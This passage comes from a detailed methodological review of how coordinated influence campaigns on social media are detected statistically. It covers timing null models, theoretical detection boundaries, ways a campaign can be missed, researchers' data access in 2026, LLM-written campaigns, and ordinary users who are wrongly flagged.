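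Windows can also separate reposts made close together, such as two at 10:59:50 and 11:00:10, which are 20 seconds apart but fall into different hourly windows. Overlapping the windows by 50% or 80%, which should reduce such splits, barely changed precision or recall. This may be partly because Panayiotou and colleagues merged each window with the next before looking for communities, which already repairs many of the splits.

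*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* replaces the window with a weight that fades over time. Two uses of an item that are Δt apart add

e^(−βΔt) / (m − 1)

to the link between the accounts, where m is the number of accounts that used the item. If β halves the weight every ten minutes, two reposts half an hour apart count one eighth as much as simultaneous ones. This removes the sharp edge, but the analyst still has to choose β. The paper picks the value that gives the highest modularity for each modality, and modularity can be high in random networks too. The method also lacks a baseline for how closely two busy strangers would act by chance.

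### Null models for timing

A null model can supply that baseline by keeping who acted on what and randomising when they acted. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes a simple version that shuffles the timestamps among all the events. Suppose Ana and Ben repost the same post at 9:00 and 9:01, and Carla reposts another at 17:00. The three times can be assigned to the three people in six ways. Ana and Ben still act a minute apart in two of them, so the p-value is 1/3.

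*Randomized reference models for temporal networks* (Gauvin, Génois and colleagues, 2018) shows that most such shuffles are maximum-entropy models with hard constraints, because they make every network with the preserved features equally likely. But some reference models for temporal networks do not maximise entropy.

Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models for timing. All four keep each account's actions on each item and give those actions new times.

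| Null model | New time for each action | Timing it attributes to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Any time between the first and last action in the modality | Only what follows from the length of that period |
| Uniform-account | Any time between the account's own first and last action | The period in which each account was active |
| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour drawn from the account's usual hours on that weekday | Active days and daily routines |
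| Item-virality | One of the times at which any account acted on that item | The rise and fall of interest in the item |

If two people in the same city both repost in the evening, this counts as synchrony under the two uniform models, but the account-activity model predicts it. Only the item-virality model predicts the burst when thousands of people repost a news flash within minutes.

These models redraw times instead of permuting them. Each is defined by a procedure rather than derived from an entropy calculation, so not all of them are maximum-entropy models in the sense of the BiCM. The uniform models come closest, because a uniform draw has the highest entropy when only the start and end of a period are fixed.

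To test a pair of accounts, the team measures the average wait between one account's action and the other's next action on each shared item. This doesn't require a time window. They then generate 100 random versions. If r of them have an average wait at least as short as the real one, the p-value for that item is (r + 1)/101.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of all the items that a pair shares by multiplying them and converting the product back into a p-value. Silva and colleagues left out the conversion. Two shared posts with p-values of 0.05 give a product of 0.0025 and a combined p-value of about 0.017. The conversion is exact only if the items are independent and the p-values are uniform under the null model. P-values estimated from 100 random versions are only approximately uniform.

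### A campaign as a hidden block

Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score,

Y = −ln p − 1.

A p-value of 1 gives a score of −1, a p-value of 0.05 gives about 2, and a p-value of 0.001 gives about 5.9. If the null model is correct, p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The scores of n accounts form a table with one row and one column per account. If the k accounts in a campaign were listed next to each other, their scores would form a k × k block with a higher average than the rest of the table. The block's average is the signal strength, μ. The analyst sees the table in arbitrary order and has to work out whether it contains such a block. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem and had already studied when it can be solved.

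The team assumes that the p-value of a campaign pair falls below any value x with probability x^(1/(1+μ)). With μ = 0, this probability is x, as for ordinary pairs. With μ = 1, about 22% of campaign pairs have a p-value below 0.05. Most campaign pairs then look ordinary, so detection has to use the whole group.

### Impossible, hard and easy

The theory divides the possible signals into three regimes. Detection is impossible if μ is below the smaller of

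√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k²,

and easy if μ is at least the smaller of

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

Anything in between is hard.

For a campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000, the first boundary is the smaller of 0.47 and 5.66, so detection is impossible below a signal of about 0.47. The second boundary is the smaller of 2.04 and 5.77, so detection is easy above about 2.04.

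The easy boundary comes from two fast tests. One of them, the sum test, adds the scores of all pairs of accounts. With 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs, and their total score has a standard deviation of about 7,070 under the null model. The campaign contributes 1,225 pairs, so its signal per pair must reach 5.77 to shift the total by one standard deviation.

The spectral test looks for a pattern in the table instead of a larger total. It uses the table's largest eigenvalue, which is high when a group of accounts have high scores with one another. For random scores, this eigenvalue is close to 2√n, here 200. The campaign's block would have an eigenvalue of 49μ on its own, and the test can detect the campaign only if that value exceeds √n, or 100. With μ = 4, the largest eigenvalue of the whole table would be about 247.

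An exhaustive search could detect weaker signals. It would add up the scores within every possible set of 50 accounts and keep the highest total. There are about 10^135 such sets, so some will reach high totals by luck, but the theory predicts that chance will rarely push any of them much above 806. The campaign's total averages 1,225μ, which passes 806 when the signal μ is about 0.66. No computer could carry out this search, which is why the range below 2.04 counts as hard.

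The team used the likelihood ratio to find where every method fails, including methods that nobody could run. This ratio is the probability of the observed scores if a campaign exists, divided by their probability if none does. When the average square of this ratio under the null model is at most e (about 2.72), the false-positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.34. "Impossible" here means that no test can be reliable. The theorem does not exclude a test that is wrong 17% of the time in each direction, which would still be better than a coin toss, whose total error is 1. Between 0.47 and 0.66, nobody has proved either that some test works or that none does.

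Larger groups are much easier to find. The formulas give these boundaries for 10,000 accounts:

| Campaign accounts | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The hard range disappears once the group has more than about n^(2/3) accounts, or roughly 460 here. A larger population also makes detection harder. If the same 50 accounts were hidden among a million, the easy boundary would rise tenfold to about 20, while the impossible boundary would rise only to about 0.6. Narrowing the data to one topic before testing can therefore make detection much easier, provided that the campaign's accounts stay in the data.

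### How firm the hard range is

The claim that fast methods must fail rests on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to link each pair among n people, then pick k people and link all of them to one another. An exhaustive search can detect this clique once k is somewhat larger than 2 log₂ n, which is about 27 for 10,000 people. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, can do so when k is much smaller than √n. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, note that no such algorithm is known.

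For campaigns of at least √n accounts, the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time test can detect signals far below the sum boundary. For smaller campaigns, the argument covers only very weak signals, up to the order of 1/ln n. With 10,000 accounts, √n is 100, so the campaign of 50 is below the threshold. For that campaign, "hard" means only that the sum and spectral tests fail, and a better fast test may exist.

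Work on cliques suggests that a better algorithm might lower the easy boundary of 2.04. The basic eigenvalue test for cliques needs about √n members, but Kunisky and Mao present an algorithm that works with about a third as many and takes roughly as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. If a similar method worked on coordination scores, the boundary would fall by a constant factor.

Cryptographers still rely on the conjecture. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, build an encryption scheme on a version of it together with a second assumption. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) disproves another long-standing assumption about hard problems and reports that AI systems helped refute several others within weeks, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Refuting the planted clique conjecture would remove the main theoretical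 support for the hard range, but it would not move the impossible boundary, because that boundary limits all tests, however long they run.

### Combining modalities

Suppose a campaign coordinates in M modalities with the same signal μ in each. The sum of a pair's M scores averages Mμ for campaign pairs and has a standard deviation of √M for ordinary pairs. Dividing the sum by √M restores the original scale and leaves a signal of √M × μ. The signal needed in each modality therefore falls by a factor of √M at every detection boundary.

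With seven modalities, the factor is about 2.65. For the campaign of 50, the impossible boundary falls from 0.47 to 0.18 and the easy boundary from 2.04 to 0.77. A signal of 0.4 in each modality would be undetectable in any one alone but above the impossible boundary when all seven are combined. A signal of 1 in each would move from hard to easy.

Real campaigns gain less from combining modalities, because the calculation assumes that every pair of accounts has something in common in all seven. In the labelled data, a typical pair that could be tested had shared items in only 1.34 of them. The campaigns also used different accounts for different kinds of action, so combining the modalities averages a strong signal with weak ones. If the 50 accounts had a signal of 3 in reposts and none in the other six modalities, the combined signal would be 3/√7, or about 1.13, and a group that was easy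 to detect from reposts alone would become hard to detect.

Iannucci and colleagues combined modalities by adding the scores and, separately, by pooling the p-values with Fisher's method. Pooling put between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations in the easy regime, depending on the null model. This was a larger share than for single modalities, and the four null models agreed on the regime more often. Pooling may spare the analyst from guessing which modality to examine, but every operation that was easy after pooling was already easy in at least one modality.

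*Detecting Coordinated Activities*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, kept the modalities as separate layers and searched for groups across all of them. Among 20 methods, this approach had the best average rank on a measure that rewards large, precise clusters. But the cluster that best matched an operation often came from one modality. The paper suggests that adding layers can split a group that is intact in a single layer.

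### What 26 operations showed

Iannucci and colleagues measured the signal of each operation by averaging the scores of its labelled accounts in each modality. Counting the pooled data as an extra layer, they had 199 layers in all. The choice of null model changed the results greatly:

| Null model | Layers in the easy regime | Control pairs' mean score (median layer) | Campaign pairs' mean score | Median F1 |
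|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The F1 scores measure how well a spectral method recovered the labelled accounts from single modalities. The method ranks accounts by their weight in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and returns as many of the top accounts as the operation has in that layer. For reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model, the median F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 earlier methods. Both figures depend on the labels, because the spectral method was given the size of the group and the earlier benchmark picked whichever cluster best matched the operation. An analyst looking for a new campaign would not have these labels.

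The predicted regimes separated good recoveries from bad ones. In easy layers the median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model, and in hard and impossible layers it was at most 0.04. This supports the theory, but the signal comes from the labels, so an analyst cannot measure it for an unknown campaign. The boundaries are more useful for working out in advance how large or how synchronised a campaign would have to be to be detectable in a given dataset.

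Control pairs should score 0 on average. In the table, the two uniform models missed this by the most, yet they recovered the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues read this as a sign of a sampling artefact, since the data include far more of each campaign account's history than of each control account's.

This could inflate the results. Suppose two accounts repost the same post two hours apart. If the data cover a single day, two random times would be that close with a probability of about 0.16. If the data cover a thousand days, the probability is below 0.001, though the test gives about 0.01 because it uses only 100 random versions. The score is about 0.8 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, although the accounts did the same thing. The uniform-account model can therefore separate campaign accounts from control accounts partly by the length of their records.

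Twitter's own detection may also bias the labels. If it mainly caught campaigns with crude timing, the labels would omit campaigns that imitated ordinary rhythms, and simple null models would look better at detecting coordination than they are.

The item-virality model has the opposite weakness. Because the data contain only a sample of ordinary users, many posts and web links have exactly two users. If each acted once, the model redraws both times from the two observed ones. The new gap is either zero or the same as before, never longer, so the p-value is always 1, even if the real gap was one second. Partly for this reason, the model found no signal in half of the layers. With complete data on each post, it might do much better.

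### Dense groups are almost everywhere

Many detection methods look for a group of accounts with unusually strong links to one another. Iannucci and colleagues tested whether finding such a group is evidence of an operation. One of their search methods starts with all accounts, repeatedly removes the one whose removal most raises the average score of the rest, and keeps the densest set this produces. They then shuffled the scores among the links 100 times, repeated the search each time, and checked whether the original group was denser than the groups from the shuffled data.

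The group the search found was significantly denser in 91% to 96% of layers, depending on the null model. But it contained more labelled accounts than a random group of the same size in only 42% to 72% of layers. Under the account-activity model, 51 layers were in the impossible regime. The search found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of the 51 groups matched the operation better than chance.

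The dense groups were often tighter than the operation itself. In the pooled data, the accounts selected by the spectral method had scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as those of the labelled accounts, but in the median operation only 4% to 22% of the selected accounts belonged to the campaign. Some of the others may have coordinated for unrelated reasons, and some may have reacted to the same events. The density test cannot separate these cases because it compares the group with shuffled scores, and organic activity is also more clustered than shuffled scores are.

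Panayiotou and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a different method. For a campaign run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, the largest community they found using one-minute windows consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, but its members rarely had more than one repost in common within a window. A filter that kept only the densest groups could have discarded this community.

### When the assumptions fail

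The boundaries assume that the null model is correct, that the scores of different pairs are independent, and that the campaign is one uniform block of known size. Small departures from these assumptions can matter a lot because there are so many pairs.

Under the account-activity null model, control pairs had a mean score of 0.005 in the median layer. Over 50 million pairs, this would add 250,000 to the total, or 35 standard deviations, so the sum test would produce a false positive on entirely organic data. Fifty campaign accounts with a signal of 2.04 per pair would add only 2,500. None of the four models accounts for both daily routines and viral items, and a model that did might also include some of the coordination in its baseline.

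The scores are not independent, because each account appears in many pairs. If Ana posts in bursts that the null model does not reproduce, her scores with Ben, Carla and everyone else can rise together. Suppose any two scores that share an account have a correlation of 0.001. With 10,000 accounts, each pair shares an account with almost 20,000 other pairs, and the standard deviation of the total becomes about 4.6 times as large. The sum test's boundary rises by the same factor, so for a campaign of 500 it would be about 0.26 instead of 0.057. Correlated scores can also create dense groups even without a campaign.

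The theory also assumes that every pair has shared items to test. In practice many pairs have none, and the team scores these 0. The zeros reduce the noise in the table, so the true boundaries may be lower than those the formulas give. Layers labelled hard or impossible may therefore be easier than their labels indicate, but the "easy" labels still hold.

A campaign can be much harder to detect when coordination is uneven across its accounts. Suppose 50 accounts work in five teams of ten and coordinate only within their teams. If coordinating pairs have a signal of 3, a single block of 50 would be easy to detect. With five teams, only 225 of the 1,225 pairs coordinate, so the average signal across the campaign falls to about 0.55. Searching for one team at a time does not help the spectral test either, because a block of ten among 10,000 accounts would need a signal of about 11.

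## How a campaign can be missed

The detection boundaries assume that the null model is correct. But if a campaign produced a large part of the observed network, a model fitted to that network will predict much of what the campaign did.

### When the campaign is part of its own baseline

In the BiDCM, this effect has a simple limit. If Ben wrote w of the N posts and Ana reposted s of them, the model expects her to repost w × s / N of Ben's posts. She can repost each of his posts only once, so the observed number is at most w. The ratio of observed to expected reposts is therefore at most

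w / (w × s / N) = N / s = 1/f,

where f is the share of all posts that Ana reposted. An account that reposts 1% of the posts can exceed its expected number a hundredfold, but at 80% the largest possible ratio is 1.25. Ben's output sets a similar limit. If he wrote a share g of the posts, the ratio cannot exceed 1/g, because Ana cannot repost more of his posts than she reposted altogether.

Suppose Ana reposted 8,000 of 10,000 posts, including all 100 of Ben's. The expected number of Ben's posts among her reposts is 80, and the Poisson probability of 100 or more is about 0.017, which would not be significant after correcting for thousands of tests. Even if Ben had written 400 posts and Ana had reposted every one, the p-value would fall only to about 10^−5.

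In an artificial network of 15 accounts, two of which amplify two others, the BiDCM filter recovers the groups well. But De Clerck and colleagues warn that the amplification would no longer be significant if the two amplified accounts wrote a large share of all posts and their amplifiers also interacted with a large share of everyone else's posts.

The same thing happened in the real data. In a Qatari operation, a single campaign account had interacted with more than 80% of all messages. Only 19% of the repost links passed the test, compared with 75% in the median operation, and many campaign accounts were cut off from the rest because they had been connected through that one account. This loss didn't show in the operation's overall score for reposts, which was still 0.85.

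The heaviest link that the filter removed from the Honduran repost network ran from the account of Juan Orlando Hernández, then the country's president, to an account that had reposted him 126 times. De Clerck and colleagues explain that this can happen when one account writes a large share of the posts and the other interacts with a large share of them. They do not report the two shares, but with a Poisson count and a cut-off of 5 × 10^−6, the filter removes a link of 126 reposts only if the null model predicted more than about 82.

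An analyst would see a heavy link disappear during filtering. The Honduran filter removed mainly light links, so sorting the removed links by weight quickly reveals the heavy ones. For each of these, the analyst can calculate the smallest p-value that any number of reposts could have produced. If that value is above the cut-off, the test could never have flagged the pair, so the lack of a validated link is not evidence that the two accounts behaved normally.

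Shared hashtags can hide a campaign in a similar way, because the BiCM preserves each hashtag's popularity, which the campaign itself may have created. Suppose every account uses ten hashtags, and the campaign accounts all use the same ten, which nobody else uses. Under the BiCM, the chance that two accounts share all ten is 0.05^20, or about 10^−26, if the campaign makes up 5% of the accounts, but rises to 0.93^20, or about 0.23, if it makes up 93%.

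The second case resembles De Clerck and colleagues' Chinese data. Before filtering, campaign accounts made up 93% of the largest component of the hashtag network, and after filtering almost none remained in it. A likely cause is that the baseline absorbed their links, although accounts with few recorded hashtags would also fail the test. In unlabelled data, an analyst would see a dense projection that almost vanishes after filtering. To find out why, they can add ordinary accounts from the same debate and refit the model. If the links come back, the baseline had absorbed them.

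### Fitting the baseline to other data

The null model can be improved without new data by keeping each post's real author fixed. This corrects for famous authors and also makes the random flows less variable. Under this model, if all posts are equally popular, Ana reposts each of Ben's 100 posts with probability 0.8, so the chance that she reposts all of them is 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^−10. The change helps detect her only if she reposts nearly all of Ben's posts. If she reposted 85, she would be only 1.25 standard deviations above the expected 80.

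Another option is to estimate ordinary behaviour from an earlier period. Data on accounts' activity and hashtags' popularity can be reused, but a new post has no earlier popularity. The approach assumes that the campaign had not yet started and that ordinary interest has stayed the same. An election or an earthquake would break the second assumption and make thousands of ordinary users look anomalous. Comparing two quiet periods gives a rough idea of how many links appear through normal drift alone.

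The analyst can also leave the tested accounts out of the fit. In the hand-solved network, eight of ten accounts repost A. Leaving out two of the eight lowers the estimated probability of reposting A only from 0.8 to 0.75, because the other six remain. Leaving out all eight lowers it to zero, because neither remaining account reposted A, and even a single repost would then look impossible. The analyst therefore needs a large population outside the suspected group and must identify the suspects in advance.

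Leaving accounts out also creates a bias. If an analyst leaves out all the supporters of a small party, that party's posts will seem unpopular and its supporters will seem to coordinate. A fair check is to leave out a group of similar size with a known innocent reason to act alike, such as the fans of a football club, and see how much more suspicious that group looks.

Adding outside posts loosens the 1/f limit. If the data included another 90,000 posts, none of which Ana reposted, her share would fall from 80% to 8%. Her expected number of reposts of Ben's posts would fall from 80 to 8, so her actual 100 would stand out. This assumes that she could have seen and reposted the additional posts. If they are in a language she does not read, or about subjects she does not follow, every regular reader of Ben's posts will stand out too.

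The Qatari account's share of all Twitter posts on the same subjects must have been far below 80%, but measuring it requires posts that Twitter's archive does not include.

### Missing posts and small networks

Even random gaps in the data weaken the test. Suppose two accounts share 12 posts and the null model predicts 2, which gives a Poisson p-value of about 10^−6. If half the posts are missing, the accounts will share about 6 with 1 expected, and the p-value rises to 0.0006. If three quarters are missing, they will share about 3 with 0.5 expected, and the p-value rises to 0.014, even though the observed count is still six times the expected count.

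Gaps in real data are rarely random, because platforms delete posts and suspend accounts that they suspect of disinformation. The missing material may therefore be what connected the campaign. In the median operation, De Clerck and colleagues could download only about half of the outside posts that campaign accounts had replied to, and in the Chinese operation only 15%. In an earlier study, they could not reconstruct a disinformation network after the platform removed a large part of the data.

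They found no correlation across the 17 operations between the share of outside posts they could download and the share of links that passed the test (p = 0.17). This is weak reassurance because the sample is small and the comparison leaves out any links that the missing posts would have created.

To measure how much depends on collecting the right hashtags, the team removed the most-used ones from the Honduran network and repeated the filtering. The largest component originally had 3,035 accounts:

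| Most-used hashtags removed | Accounts in the largest component |
|---|---|
| None | 3,035 |
| 0.05% | 3,486 |
| 0.1% | 3,058 |
| 1% | 1,535 |

Removing 1% of the hashtags halved the component, and the proportion of campaign accounts in it also fell. The small initial rise is probably because the most popular hashtags contribute heavily to the expected overlap, so without them, sharing other hashtags looks more surprising. Removing the most popular hashtags is a deliberately severe test, since networks with a few very popular nodes usually withstand random losses much better. The test is still relevant to anyone who collects posts by keyword, because they may overlook the campaign's main hashtag.

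An analyst with incomplete data sees a smaller and looser group, or none, and cannot tell from the filtered network what is missing. The analyst can gauge whether the data are too sparse by deleting a random half of the posts, or the most popular hashtags, and running the test again. If most of the validated links disappear, the original data were probably too sparse as well, and a fuller collection would reveal more links.

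In very small networks, even perfect agreement may not be significant. If ten accounts each use two of ten equally popular hashtags, then under the BiCM two accounts share any given hashtag with a probability of 0.04, and they share two or more with a probability of about 0.06. Two accounts with identical hashtags would therefore not be significant at the 0.05 level, even without a correction for multiple testing. The analyst can again check for this problem by calculating the smallest possible p-value before looking at any overlaps.

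De Clerck and colleagues suggest that small size may explain why no hashtag link was significant in two of the operations. The Iranian operation's network of reposts and replies had only 197 accounts. But every account in the largest component of its unfiltered hashtag network belonged to the campaign, so the baseline may also have incorporated the campaign's own activity. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

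### What data researchers can obtain in late 2026

The downloads De Clerck and colleagues made in 2021 would be much harder today. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

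The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those used each month by at least 45 million people, or about 10% of the EU population, to give researchers access to data. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 to a list that already covered X, TikTok and Meta's platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40(12), researchers request publicly accessible data directly from the platform. Under Article 40(4), they ask national regulators for vetted status, which can give access to data that is not public. They must first consider whether public data would be sufficient, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

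The vetted route had produced no data by mid-September 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). None had won approval by 16 September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early application for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, including hashtag-based posts that TikTok's research interface had failed to return. The team applied in October 2025, on the day the portal opened, and was rejected in February 2026. The regulator found, among other things, that the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames it wanted. This requirement is difficult to meet for network analysis, which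 may need data on many ordinary accounts just to fit the baseline.

Access to public data varies by platform. Bruns cites a tracker of applications in which X rejected about three quarters and TikTok approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms prohibit researchers from collecting public posts independently (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

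Approved researchers may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one test account on TikTok before the 2025 German election and one on Instagram before the 2024 US election. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for them through the platforms' research interfaces. Up to about half of the posts were missing, along with up to about 83% of the accompanying metadata. The two accounts followed mainly political content, and both platforms have since changed what they provide, so the figures may not hold for other material or for today's interfaces.

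The audit also found limits as low as about 1,000 requests a week. At one request per account, querying 10,000 accounts would take ten weeks. If an interface leaves out certain kinds of posts or accounts, the sample is smaller and the baseline describes a different population from the one that took part in the debate.

Democracy Reporting International (2025) reports that TikTok and Meta also limit what researchers can export, and that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a closed environment that checks every script and releases only aggregated results. Under such rules, an analyst might be able to publish the number of validated links but not the list of linked accounts, which other researchers would need to check the finding.

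### Campaigns that share few items

More data will not help if the accounts share little that can be counted. Some campaign accounts in Twitter's archive never posted, so De Clerck and colleagues could not connect them under any null model. Language models broaden this problem because they can write a different text for each account. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulated Telegram for testing detection methods, notes that paraphrase and translation remove much of the overlap that earlier methods relied on.

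Two accounts that push the same claim in different words share no item in an account-item network. Their overlap is zero and their p-value is 1, however closely they work together. Reposts of the same post still count as overlap, because each repost links the account to that post. Rewording therefore hides the most coordination from methods based on duplicated text.

Campaigns are also hard to detect from individual messages. *TeleTwin* cites evidence of such botnets in real use, and a simulation in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate. Research summarised in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) found that people identify AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, about as well as guessing. In that paper's own simulations, adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of participants against the proposition by 12.5% in a debate on abortion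 and by 33.2% in one on capitalism. Each message looked ordinary, and only the overall distribution of opinion changed. The effect on real people could be quite different.

These accounts may still leave other traces. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models running on ordinary hardware could sustain political personas, and that the design of the persona explained their behaviour better than the choice of model. He argues that this consistency could help to identify them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes coordination emerging among agents in simulated information operations, which suggests that some campaigns of this kind would have shared actions. No published study seems to have measured how well a maximum-entropy test detects such campaigns. The labelled operations date from 2021 or earlier, so scores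 on them are a poor guide.

With a campaign like this, an analyst would see few validated links in the filtered network while one opinion suddenly became more common. Real news can produce the same pattern. As a check, the analyst could group messages by meaning, treat each group as an item and fit the BiCM again. *TeleTwin* proposes comparing messages with multilingual sentence embeddings, which represent texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings are close together, but leaves open how much coordination this would recover.

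Broad groups bring back the 1/f limit. Suppose the analyst sorts all messages into 20 equally popular themes and each account covers ten of them. Two accounts would be expected to share five themes by chance and can share at most ten, so the ratio of observed to expected overlap cannot exceed two. Under the BiCM, the chance of sharing ten or more is about 0.014, so even complete agreement would not be significant after correction for many tests. Narrow groups avoid this limit but may separate paraphrases of the same message.

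A more direct check is to add a simulated campaign to the real data and count how many of its accounts the test detects. This measures the test's sensitivity without needing labels for the real accounts, even when data are missing or the null model absorbs the campaign. But the result applies only to campaigns that behave like the simulated one.

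## When an unusual pattern is not inauthentic

Tests can also flag people who are not deceiving anyone. If a null model preserves only activity and popularity, overlap from any other cause counts as an anomaly, and ordinary users overlap for many reasons.

### Why ordinary users exceed the baseline

Accounts can share unusually many reposts because they have the same interests, even if they don't coordinate. Suppose a debate has 200 equally popular posts, 100 from each of two parties, and every account reposts 20 posts, all from its own side. The BiCM gives each account a probability of 0.1 of reposting any post, so it predicts that two accounts will share 200 × 0.1² = 2 posts on average. But two supporters of the same party who choose independently will share 100 × 0.2² = 4 on average. If they share 8, the BiCM gives a p-value of about 0.001, although two such supporters would share at least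 that many about 2% of the time.

Recommendation systems can have a much larger effect. According to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), large platforms say they suggest connections mainly based on shared contacts and common interests. Suppose two strangers each repost 20 of 10,000 equally popular posts. They should share 0.04 posts on average. If an algorithm showed both of them the same 100 posts and they reposted only from those, they would share 4 on average. Public data do not record what each user saw, so a null model cannot include it. The algorithm's effect is also hard to isolate by observation, according to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), because recommended posts change whom people connect with and the algorithm then learns from those connections.

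Events also make people act alike. Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which their classifier most often labeled legitimate communities as campaigns. They traced the errors on three of those days to the US State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The other seven days had little activity, and the errors had no obvious cause.

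Some groups openly coordinate to amplify posts. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) found fans of the South Korean band BTS among accounts collected for their election posts. Two music awards were accepting votes on Twitter at the time, and the fans openly asked one another for set numbers of reposts and replies. Fans of Taylor Swift did the same.

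Genuine and deceptive participants can belong to the same group. *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) notes that sincere activists can become "unwitting agents" of a state's operation by spreading its material. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination.

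### A claim of cooperation between states

Comparing an apparent pattern with the behaviour of real people can show how much of it is ordinary. Wang and colleagues combined the accounts that Twitter attributed to each state and reported that thirteen states interacted deliberately and strategically. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined this claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, using 26 labelled campaigns from 16 countries and their control accounts.

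One study looked at reposts and replies between campaigns and at five kinds of similarity: reposting the same posts, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, reposting the same accounts within ten seconds, and writing similar text. When each state's accounts were combined, the Egyptian-Emirati and Qatari campaigns seemed to be connected through reposts and replies, and the Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns through similar content.

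For reposts and replies, they gave each account i a suspiciousness score towards another state's campaign c:

(S_ic / S_i) × (S_ic / P_c).

For reposts, S_ic is the number of times i reposted the campaign, S_i is the total number of reposts i made, and P_c is the campaign's total number of posts. An account that made 100 reposts, 10 of them from a campaign with 1,000 posts, scores 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If the account had made only 20 reposts and the campaign had only 50 posts, the same 10 reposts would score 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Like the BiDCM, the score adjusts for the reposter's activity and the author's output, but its baseline comes from control accounts.

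The team then used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group's tend to be higher. The campaign accounts' values were not significantly higher in any of the 197 tests. For the Egyptian-Emirati and Qatari campaigns, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. The lowest reported p-value was 0.39, so the result doesn't depend on the correction for multiple testing.

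This removes the statistical support for the earlier claim, but it doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. The test compares whole groups, so a few cooperating accounts among Russia's 3,918 would barely change the ranks. Some groups were also very small, with 29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh.

The controls may also have set too high a standard. If campaign and control accounts behaved alike, the campaign accounts should have had the higher values in about half of the 197 tests, but Pantè and colleagues list only nine such cases. The control accounts therefore seem to have had stronger links across countries than the campaign accounts, which could hide a modest amount of real cooperation. The team acknowledges that choosing controls by hashtag can produce conversations broader or narrower than the operation's own.

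### Rapid reposting in Moldova's 2024 election

Prominent accounts can look like the centre of a campaign simply because many people repost them quickly. In *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026) studied 45,695 posts by 30,940 accounts on X from August to October 2024. They linked accounts through reposts made within a time limit and compared three such limits.

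A 60-second limit gave the clearest sign of synchronised activity, but it covered few reposts and produced a small network. A 24-hour limit covered nearly all reposts, including those that reflected general interest in trending topics. The team chose one hour as a compromise and treated the result as a broad sign of amplification, not as evidence of an organised effort. In all three networks, a few accounts had far more links than the rest.

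The core of the one-hour network had 5,501 accounts. Its best-connected members included Maia Sandu, who won the election, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, journalists, news outlets, activists and an account that satirises Vladimir Putin. People who follow a president often repost her within the hour, particularly around a vote, and about a third of the study's posts came from the three days around the first round. The data collection also targeted engagement with selected prominent accounts, which may have made them look more central. Piras and colleagues warn against reading these patterns as evidence of inauthentic coordination.

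The analysis did not test the network against a null model. A configuration model would have fixed each account's number of links, so only an excess of reposts between particular accounts could have counted as an anomaly, not Sandu's popularity.

A second network might be a better place to look for a campaign. Excluding reposts, it linked 436 accounts that had written very similar messages within an hour of one another. The team lists coordinated messaging, shared attention to events and common narratives as possible explanations, but could not identify the central accounts because it had no usernames.

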